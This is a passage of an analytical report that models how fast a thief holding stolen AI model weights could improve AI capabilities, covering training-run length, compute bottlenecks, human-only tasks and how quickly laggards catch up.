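Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics, for the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. It varies widely between loops. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

A laboratory whose training runs always take three months completes only four a year, so by Ord's argument about separate rounds, its capability stays finite on every date, however large the gains are. Even if every run squared a capability score that started at 2, the score would still be finite, at 65,536 after one year and about 10^77 after two.

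Ord shows that a loop can reach infinity if and only if the lengths of all its future turns add up to a finite time and its gains add up without limit. Turns of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, fit into one year. Turns of a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, also keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so the loop never reaches infinity, however large its gains. Large gains can also be misleading. In the squaring example, the time the score takes to double falls towards zero, but each generation still takes three months.

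If each of a thief's training runs takes three months and doubles capability, its AI improves 16-fold a year, every year. To speed up that growth, the thief needs bigger gains from each successive run or shorter runs. Ord expects most real loops to reach a shortest possible generation time, after which growth settles into a fast exponential and later levels off. He adds that this doesn't guarantee safety, since research at a constant ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

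Changing scaffolds and prompts gives a thief a very short generation time, but Ord doubts that these changes alone can sustain a self-improvement loop, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He expects an agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold to improve somewhat and then stall unless the model itself changed.

### Shorter runs and their cost

Training runs do not have to stay at three months, as Eth and Davidson argued in 2025, before Ord's paper. In their example, researchers make training 30 times as efficient when runs take two months. The researchers could use a threefold gain to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If each run could be somewhat shorter than the one before, run lengths could approach zero, and the need to retrain would delay an acceleration without preventing it.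 Eth and Davidson also point out that companies choose how long a run lasts. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date by the time it is finished, so a company has good reason to accept a smaller model sooner.

Ord agrees that shortening training runs in this way would work mathematically, but expects run length to reach a minimum. Eth and Davidson do not claim that real runs would avoid such a limit, and concede that keeping r up might prevent runs from getting steadily shorter. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, wrote in September 2026 that runs could still take three months or more and that there was no direct evidence on how much they would slow progress.

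Efficiency gains used to shorten a training run cannot also be used to train a better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this slows acceleration. His median assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory also has to halve the length of its run. This takes one more doubling, which lets it train an equally good model on half the compute and so in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the laboratory needs two.

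The penalty is much larger if automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. Davidson modelled a laboratory that has just trained its first fully automated researcher and then splits its compute between research and continued training. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model, a measure of how quickly progress would accelerate. The last row also assumes a faster start.

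| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The first column assumes that a laboratory can use every improvement immediately, as it can with better prompts or cheaper inference, and that such gains have no ceiling. It is therefore the best case for a thief that only tunes the stolen model. The last column assumes enough compute to repeat the original training run in 100 days. A thief with a tenth of that compute would need 1,000 days for the same amount of training, so it would take far longer than the victim to produce each new generation of the model, even with identical methods.

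### A thief that trains and a thief that only tunes

This example combines the ceiling and the delay, using illustrative figures calculated from Jones's law rather than published estimates. Two thieves steal the same model that automates AI research, and each can run enough copies to do research at five times the ordinary pace, as in Banerjee's example of a stolen GPT-8. Their chips stay constant, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Both already have training methods as good as the victim's.

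One thief applies each discovery to the stolen model immediately and never trains a new one. Nobody has measured how much a model can improve without a new training run, so this example assumes that tuning, tools and more efficient inference can together raise the research done per chip at most tenfold. Another thief does no tuning. It spends three months on research and then trains one model after another, each for three months on half its chips, using the methods it knows when that run starts.

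| Months after the theft | Only tunes: AI research effort (1 = day of the theft) | Only tunes: pace of research (1 = ordinary) | Trains new models: AI research effort | Trains new models: pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 10 | 1.3 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 10 | 1.0 | 72 | 3.7 |

The thief that can only tune the stolen model is well ahead at first. Its research speeds up to 6.3 times the ordinary pace before it reaches the limit of what tuning can do, after about four and a half months. It keeps making discoveries after that, but it cannot use them to improve its AI researchers, and each new discovery is harder to make. After two years its research is back to roughly the ordinary pace. It would still gain a great deal from its large store of unused methods if it could ever train a new model with them.

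The thief that trains slows down during the first half-year. Just before its first new model is ready, its research runs at about 1.5 times the ordinary pace, because training uses half its chips and its AI researchers have not improved. Its pace overtakes the other thief's around the ninth month and then keeps rising slowly. If r were below 1, its pace would eventually fall too.

In practice, a thief that could train new models would tune as well. If tuning each new model could also give a tenfold gain, a thief that did both would have about 90 times its original AI research effort after one year, compared with 10 times from tuning alone and 4.5 times from training alone. That assumption is generous, since the gains from tuning one model may not be available again on the next. But the fast and slow loops are still worth more together, because tuning raises the number and skill of the AI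 researchers during a training run, and the new model raises the limit on what tuning can achieve.

The ceiling on gains from tuning matters less than the length of the training runs. If tuning could raise research effort only threefold, the first thief's research would run at 1.6 times the ordinary pace after a year instead of 2.0 times. If the second thief's training runs took six months instead of three, its AI research effort after two years would be about 9 times the original level instead of 72 times, and its research would run at about twice the ordinary pace instead of 3.7 times. A thief with half the victim's training compute would need six-month runs to train an equal model with the same methods.

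## Experiments and the tasks AI cannot do as limits on the loop

A stolen model can propose a change to a training method in seconds, but testing the change requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time. In most of the examples so far, a thief's research speeds up with the number and quality of its AI researchers, regardless of how much it can test. If testing is the bottleneck, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

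Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* why the need for experiments may or may not limit the loop. More thinking can partly replace testing, because a careful researcher designs better experiments, tries ideas on small models and drops the least promising. Sceptics reply that every good idea eventually needs a large, expensive test.

### How far thinking can replace testing

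Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that produces a given amount of research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

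Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs into research effort, R, with a standard formula:

R = [γ × E^p + (1 − γ) × L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is research labour (human and AI), and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, p is −1 and research effort is R = 2/(1/E + 1/L), which equals 1 when there is one unit of each input. If E stays fixed, ten times the labour raises R to 1.8 and a hundred times raises it to 1.98, but no amount raises it above 2. If the parallel-work exponent, λ, is 0.6, unlimited AI researchers would make research only about 1.5 times as fast.

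The table holds experimental compute at 1 while labour increases. The highest σ, 2.58, is one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. The loop gain is r, set at 1.2, multiplied by the percentage rise in effort from 1% more labour. The figures illustrate the formula and are not published estimates.

| Research labour | Effort (loop gain) if σ = 0.5 | Effort (loop gain) if σ = 1 | Effort (loop gain) if σ = 2.58 |
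|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) |
| 10 | 1.8 (0.11) | 3.2 (0.6) | 4.6 (0.96) |
| 100 | 1.98 (0.01) | 10 (0.6) | 35 (1.13) |

All three laboratories start with the same loop gain. If σ is 0.5, the gain falls almost to zero as the number of AI researchers grows, but if σ is 2.58, it passes the threshold of 1 once labour has grown about 14-fold.

Whitfill and Wu derive a general rule for a laboratory with fixed compute and fully automated research. If σ is above 1, the loop eventually accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if improvements get easier to find as A rises. Progress would then also accelerate with a constant team of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

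A σ slightly below 1 may still allow a large speed-up. With equal weights, effort is capped at 16 times its starting level when σ is 0.8 and at 512 times when σ is 0.9. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That is near the top of the range he and Houlden forecast for the initial speed-up from full automation, so such a cap would hardly affect their forecast for the first months.

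### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what laboratories bought between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have shifted heavily towards compute. Their 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They compared each firm's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute. On logarithmic scales, the slope of that relationship is σ. They assumed that AI did none of the research in those years.

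The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66, depending on how it is calculated. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with plentiful AI researchers could largely do without extra experiments.

This calculation treats all compute alike, but a test that was useful for studying GPT-2 may be of little use for a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the laboratory's largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, and allowed for a constant benefit from extrapolating small experiments to large models. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 by the other method). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable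 from zero. Taken at face value, it means that extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. They say the raw-compute version uses better data, but that accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate if that version were correctly specified.

The frontier version has a more serious weakness because no firm publishes its research compute over time. The paper instead takes a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applies that ratio to every firm in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and the paper warns that its estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The calculation therefore explains research compute per employee mostly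 with the same series multiplied by three, so its very close fit to the data is little evidence in its favour.

The ratio itself is in doubt. The headcounts include staff who do no research, some of the wages come from job advertisements, and the mix of chips each firm used is partly guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the raw-compute version, but an error that changed over the decade would distort both versions.

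Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. The frontier estimates did all stay between −0.77 and 0.13, but the raw-compute estimates were less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be below 1. When they priced compute differently, σ was 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements. Even so, with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap effort at more than 300 times its starting level.

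Another reason to doubt that labour and raw compute are strong complements is that laboratories keep buying chips even though compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If the two had to stay in proportion, the extra chips would have stopped helping long ago. This argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because the number of those per researcher may have changed much less. A model based on near-frontier experiments describes how laboratories work more believably, but its estimate of σ rests on worse data, so the value of σ is still open.

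### The discount for fixed compute

If σ is 1, research effort has no cap, but each doubling of labour raises it less than it would if labour were the only input. In a 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill estimate how much less from compute's share of research spending, because in a competitive market a 1% rise in compute should raise research effort by that share of 1%. They guess that the share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use two thirds. Labour then accounts for one third, so r has to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate on fixed compute.

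They estimated r for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, using annual growth rates, in natural logs, of 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Weighting the inputs by their shares of spending gives an r of about 0.96, which the discount divides by three, leaving about 0.3. When they measured effort by counting research papers, r was higher. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, which the discount reduces to 0.63 and 0.42. Only the upper end of the range for language models, 3.21, stays above 1 after the discount, at 1.07.

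Forethought's median r of 1.2 includes a cut of only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to allow for fixed compute. If Davidson and Houlden had cut r by two thirds instead, it would have fallen to about 1.3, and their two later adjustments, multiplying by 9/16 and then subtracting 0.5, would have brought it down to about 0.25.

Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson point out, but they don't remove the limit if experiments must be near the frontier. An algorithm that doubles training efficiency improves experiments and the main training run equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Laboratories would gain only if they could learn about their best models from experiments that used an ever smaller fraction of the main run's compute.

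Ho and Whitfill also point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones's law leaves out these delays, so it overstates progress when the number of researchers jumps suddenly, as it would just after a theft.

### Tasks that only people can do

Some research tasks may resist automation even when experiments are plentiful, perhaps including choosing a direction for a whole research programme. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as a possible weakness of AI agents. If such tasks are essential, they become the bottleneck as work on everything else speeds up, which economists call the Baumol effect.

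Automation that advances fast enough can overcome such bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues found, and Tadepalli's model shows what "fast enough" means. It has its own elasticity of substitution, between research tasks instead of between labour and compute. With unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed:

Human researchers × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, this gives the sixfold limit described earlier for a laboratory that has automated half its tasks. He considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, which put that limit anywhere from 2 to about 60. For a laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks, the range is from 10 to more than 700,000. The limit is therefore almost impossible to know. Automating more tasks also raises it, and acceleration depends on whether it rises quickly enough.

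When λ equals the difficulty exponent, β, and σ is 0.61, acceleration continues only if each tripling of algorithmic efficiency removes at least 35% of the remaining human-only tasks. If tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), the required share rises to two thirds.

Recent trends would meet even the harder requirement. Setting σ to zero in Tadepalli's calculation, with his other central values unchanged, lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above the threshold of 1. However, he measures automation by the length of task an AI can complete, and assumes it can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. A researcher may take only an hour to choose between two projects, and AI may still do it badly. If the human-only tasks are hard for reasons other than length, they could persist while the time horizon keeps doubling. The calculation also leaves out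 experimental compute, so it doesn't show what happens when a laboratory is short of both experiments and human judgement.

This ceiling is proportional to the number of human researchers, so a thief with 50 of them has a twentieth of the ceiling that a victim with 1,000 has, even with the same model and unlimited chips. If nobody in a criminal group could do the tasks the AI cannot do, the group's research effort under the formula would be zero until a better model could do them all. A real group would do them badly, but it would still gain much less from the model than a rival laboratory would.

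### Growth spurts

AI may also be able to improve only one part of model-building. In the two-component example from Cunningham and colleagues, the total compute needed is the sum of what each part needs, so 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is the efficiency of the whole process and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. If the parts start out equal and AI makes one of them nine times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. After that, another 10% improvement in the same part makes the whole process only about 1% more efficient.

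Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, if the low-level routines that do arithmetic on a chip already run at half the chip's full efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for overall progress to accelerate. With β at 0.5 and nobody improving the other part, meeting it even at the start of this example requires the feedback from algorithms through AI capabilities to research to be at least four times as strong as it would need to be if AI could improve everything. Faster progress in one component is therefore weak evidence that the whole loop is accelerating.

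METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point at which it flattened is unreliable. Still, the agents ran out of ideas quickly on a task that should favour AI, since speed is easy to measure.

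A thief who takes only the weights could have the same kind of spurt in its own code, using the model to find improvements that the victim had probably already made. This would look like rapid progress from outside, but it would be mostly catching up. It would stop where the victim's spurt had stopped unless the thief's people could improve the remaining parts.

### A thief with few experiments

Suppose a stolen model multiplies a thief's research labour 100-fold while the thief's experimental compute stays the same. The gain depends on how labour and compute were balanced before the theft. The table gives the two equal weight and shows how many times research effort rises.

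| Before the theft | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour 1, experimental compute 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Labour 1, experimental compute 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 72 |

The thief in the lower row could be a state with many good scientists and few chips. If σ is 0.5, its scientists were already short of experiments, and a hundred times as much labour adds only 10% to its research effort. If σ is 2.58, the state gains more than the balanced laboratory, because the new researchers replace the experiments it could not run. Experts who disagree about σ will therefore disagree about whether export controls on chips (limits on selling them to certain countries) also reduce the damage from a theft.

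Under the frontier version, a thief with little compute can ease the limit on experiments by keeping its own training runs small, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute relative to the size of those runs. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute for both research and training can run just as many experiments at its own scale, but only a tenth as many if it tries to train a model as large as the victim's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and that a laboratory with fixed compute might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A thief could use the stolen AI to look for such methods, though nobody has shown how much progress this would bring.

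The value of σ also affects whether stealing the weights or stealing the victim's research records does more harm. If σ is low, the thief lacks experimental results more than it lacks researchers, so records of what worked and what failed are more useful to it than the weights. If σ is high, the weights alone give the thief most of what it needs.

### Experiments that would settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the role of compute directly, by randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. That question has not been settled by spending data. They also propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, since progress that depends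 on data might not continue in a loop driven by algorithms.

Four groups would be enough to estimate σ in a trial that varied both labour and compute. One group would get the usual amounts, one twice the labour, one twice the compute and one twice both. If σ is 1, multiplying the two separate gains gives the gain from doubling both. The product is smaller than the joint gain if labour and compute are complements, and larger if they are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers for the same three comparisons in a cheap survey.

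Doubling is probably too small a change to give a clear answer. With equal weights and λ at 0.6, doubling both inputs speeds up research 1.52-fold. Multiplying the speed-ups from doubling each input separately gives 1.41 if σ is 0.5 and 1.58 if σ is 2.58. To tell these cases apart, a manager would have to guess each speed-up to within a few per cent, and a trial would need a great many teams.

Increasing labour tenfold while keeping compute constant would be more informative. Effort would rise 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, which would speed up research about 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold respectively. No company could hire ten times as many researchers for a month's trial, but it could run ten times as many agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make such experiments cheaper. This would also test the kind of labour a thief would get, including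 any tendency of copies of one model to duplicate each other's work.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will resolve the whole debate, since the models used to interpret them may be wrong. Testing whether an algorithm works at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

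## Whether research is easier for those who start behind

A thief that starts behind its victim has worse models, and often fewer chips and experienced people. But the discoveries it still has to make may be easier than the ones the victim is pursuing now, because the victim made those same discoveries months ago with less compute and weaker AI. If so, a lagging laboratory could improve its methods faster than the leader with the same amount of research.

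### The advantage of backwardness

In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described this pattern in countries. He argued that those that industrialised late, such as Germany and Russia, did so in faster spurts than Britain had. They could install the newest machinery without inventing it, and the further behind they were, the more technology they could borrow. But they also needed institutions that could raise and direct large sums, a role he thought investment banks had played in Germany and the state in Russia.

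In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps turned the idea into an equation. Let T be the best technology known anywhere and A the technology that a follower actually uses:

Growth rate of A = Φ × (T − A)/A

Φ is the speed at which the follower absorbs what others know. Nelson and Phelps thought it rises with education, since educated farmers and managers adopt new methods sooner. Suppose that Φ is 0.1 and T grows by 2% a year. A follower whose technology is half as good as the best then grows by 10% a year, five times as fast as the leader. Its growth slows as the gap narrows, and settles at 2% when T is 20% above A. Better education would narrow this remaining gap but leave long-run growth at 2%, so education has only a level effect in this model.

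If the follower in this equation could copy nothing from the leader, Φ would be zero and the follower would not grow. In Jones's law, the follower makes every discovery itself, but being behind still helps.

### Easier discoveries in AI research

Jones's law gives a laboratory's growth rate as δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If two laboratories have the same research effort, dividing one rate by the other cancels everything except the difference in A:

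Laggard's growth rate ÷ leader's growth rate = (leader's A ÷ laggard's A)^β

The thief in the earlier examples is eight months behind, so the victim's methods are 2.1 times as efficient. If the difficulty exponent, β, is 0.5, the thief's methods improve about 1.4 times as fast as the victim's. If the victim's efficiency triples every year, the thief's at first grows almost fivefold a year. The thief would improve 1.2 times as fast as the victim if β were 0.25, and 2.1 times as fast if it were 1. This advantage shrinks as the thief catches up. With β at 0.5, it falls to 1.2 times when the thief is four months behind, and it disappears when the gap closes.

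Under Jones's law, the gap also becomes constant when the follower does less research than the leader. Suppose both laboratories triple their research effort every year, but the follower always does half as much. Its methods fall behind until the remaining discoveries are easy enough to make up for its smaller effort. From then on, its methods match those the leader had about seven and a half months earlier, when the leader's effort was half its current size.

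Automation changes this, because a laboratory with worse methods also has worse AI researchers. The loop gain, ρ, lowers the exponent from β to β(1 − ρ), as in the earlier calculation of how a head start fades. The table shows the thief's pace as a multiple of the victim's when both have the same staff and chips and β is 0.5. These figures come from the equations, not from published estimates.

| Who does the thief's research | 8 months behind | 24 months behind |
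|---|---|---|
| People only (ρ = 0) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| People and its own models (ρ = 0.585) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| People and its own models (ρ = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People and its own models (ρ = 1.2) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| People and the victim's stolen model | 1.4 | 3.0 |

At a loop gain of 1, where loop gain is the strength of the feedback from AI to research, a laggard's worse AI researchers exactly cancel the benefit of its easier problems. Above 1, a laggard that relies on its own models falls further behind. Stealing the victim's model restores the full benefit of easier problems, because the thief can then work on them with AI researchers as good as the victim's. A higher loop gain increases both what a laggard loses by using its own models and what it gains by stealing a better one.

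The table includes only the part of the gap between the thief's and victim's models that comes from methods. In the earlier examples, compute also contributed to the gap, so the stolen model helped more. In those examples, the thief took about six months to match the methods behind the stolen model. By then its problems were as hard as the victim's had been on the day of the theft, and the advantage had ended.

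### How fast laggards catch up

Measurements of AI progress show how quickly developers match results that others have already achieved, though they do not isolate this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of general algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. Two later estimates also cover post-training, with Whitfill and colleagues (2025) putting the improvement at 3.5-fold a year and Ho (2026) at tenfold.

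A much higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a capability index, then fits a line to those in each group that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The fitted lines imply that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, taking the median across capability levels, or about 60-fold a year (halving every two months), taking a weighted average.

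The author expects neither number to hold exactly and, taking other evidence into account, predicts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the method is unreliable because its estimates for single capability levels ranged from barely any progress to many thousandfold a year. He also suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author left them out, the weighted average fell only from 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other objections still stand. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which uses extra compute that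 isn't counted as training compute.

Although Shah criticized the method, he agreed that the cost of matching an existing model would fall much faster than threefold a year. For one capability level, he forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the year to September 2026, with an 80% range from roughly fourfold to 60-fold.

The lag between developers is another way to measure catching up. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights secret. In Epoch AI's daily comparisons from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months on Epoch's capabilities index. An earlier Epoch comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

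The four-month figure uses a generous definition of "level". Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates. If the open model's central score must be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch warns that the true lag may be longer, since open models do worse on tests with private questions and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

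Later results on particular skills also point to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026, and of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly in September. It also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

Nelson and Phelps's equation predicts a lag that stays at a few months, with followers improving about as fast as the leaders but remaining behind them. A steady lag does not show whether followers keep up because their discoveries are easier or because they can copy.

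### How much of the catching up is copying

Easier discoveries alone would give a follower a modest advantage. Suppose the follower has the same research effort as the leader, both triple their effort every year, and the parallel-work exponent, λ, is 0.5. When progress is steady, difficulty rises just fast enough to cancel the growth in effort. The follower's pace relative to the leader's is therefore the factor by which the leader's effort grew during the lag, raised to the power λ. This is 1.2 for a four-month lag and 1.4 for a seven-month lag. The table converts these into yearly efficiency gains for each of the three estimates of general progress.

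| General progress per year | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 3.7-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 4.5-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 16-fold | 24-fold |

If general progress is threefold or 3.5-fold a year, easier discoveries explain only a small part of the 16-fold to 60-fold catch-up that MIRI measured. If it is tenfold, they could explain the median of 16-fold and the prediction of 20-fold without any copying. The match is only rough, because MIRI tracked whichever model reached a score with the least compute, rather than a single laboratory catching up. Researchers therefore cannot use catch-up rates to determine how much easier research is for a laggard until they agree on how fast the leaders are improving.

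The size of the lag is clearer evidence, because the followers put less effort into research than the leaders do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute and people contribute equally to research and the followers have as many people, a tenfold difference in compute cuts research effort to about a third. By Jones's law, the followers should then be where the leaders were when they did a third as much research, about a year earlier. Having less compute to train the models themselves would put them further behind. But open-weight developers are only four to seven months behind by Epoch's measures, so they are probably getting a good part of their progress from others.

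Followers catch up partly through distillation, which IFP estimates halves the Chinese lag. They also read published research and build on each other's models. Sources in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and other Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training. Some of them called this a more efficient way of copying homework than distillation. The account is second-hand, but it would explain how laboratories with little compute keep up without making all the easier discoveries themselves.

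A thief could read published papers and download open models before the theft, so any progress they bring would have happened anyway. Theft adds only what the victim has kept secret, and the measured catch-up rates overstate how quickly a thief would work out those secrets through its own research.

Leading companies, including Anthropic, also keep many of their methods secret. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, secrecy lowers Φ, the speed of copying. If a four-month lag came entirely from slow copying, and the leader's efficiency tripled every year, halving Φ would widen the lag to about seven months, and halving it again, to about 11 months. Secrecy would not remove the laggard's advantage in Jones's law, because the laggard makes the easier discoveries on its own. A company that releases a model reveals that its capabilities are achievable, even if it doesn't explain how it achieved them.

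So secrecy makes a stolen model more valuable, because it slows the thief's other ways of catching up and leaves more easy discoveries for the stolen AI to make.

### Discoveries that need large experiments

A thief with few chips may not find it easy to repeat the victim's old discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how the value of well-known pretraining improvements depends on the amount of compute. They trained small language models with and without particular changes and measured the difference in compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

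Most changes helped by the same factor at every scale tested, and few were worth more than a doubling of compute. Their gains also overlapped. A modern model with all the changes was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. A thief that copied a list of known improvements would therefore gain much less than the product of the gains their inventors reported.

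Two changes became more valuable as compute grew. The larger was the move from LSTMs, the networks that most language models used until 2017, to transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move reduced the compute needed 352-fold.

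The other change was a new rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. It gave about a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. The old rule, published in 2020, did about as well at the scales its inventors had tested, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments would have seen almost no difference. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some changes might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory with little compute would reject those.

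Together the two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed improvement between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Overall efficiency rose about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For small training runs it rose less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At the smallest budgets the gain could have been as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that cheaper hardware would have given over ten years.

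Larger laboratories therefore gain more from the same methods. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, eight months of progress makes methods 1.6 times as efficient, compared with 1.3 times if it grows 1.5-fold a year. A thief with few chips would find it harder to make the most important discoveries and would gain less from those it did make.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 assume that the trends continue to far larger training runs. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made LSTMs look better. They tested no changes to the training data and nothing invented after 2023, so the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on small experiments mixed, because researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small training runs and may get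 better at it.

The finding that small-scale pretraining improves slowly seems to conflict with MIRI's finding that developers can match earlier frontier models with ever smaller training budgets. Both could be right if most of the fast catching up happens after pretraining or comes from distilling larger models. A thief with few chips could then catch up quickly, but it would depend on access to better models and would not make the leader's discoveries itself.

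Stolen weights would also solve part of the problem of scale. A thief who can run the model knows its architecture, and in this study a single change of architecture accounted for 72% of the measured progress. The thief can also tell how large the model is, though not how much data it was trained on. The thief can learn from the weights that a design works at full scale, which the victim may have needed enormous experiments to find out. The thief would still need enough compute to train a model large enough to benefit from the design.

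### Whether a thief can do more than catch up

In both equations, a follower's advantage shrinks as it catches up. Suppose a thief has as many chips and people as its victim and steals every new model the victim builds. Its research effort always equals the victim's, and its problems are always a little easier. With β at 0.5 and the victim's efficiency tripling every year, an eight-month gap in methods shrinks to a little over four months after one year and a little over two after two years, but never closes completely. To overtake the victim, the thief would have to do more research or do it better.

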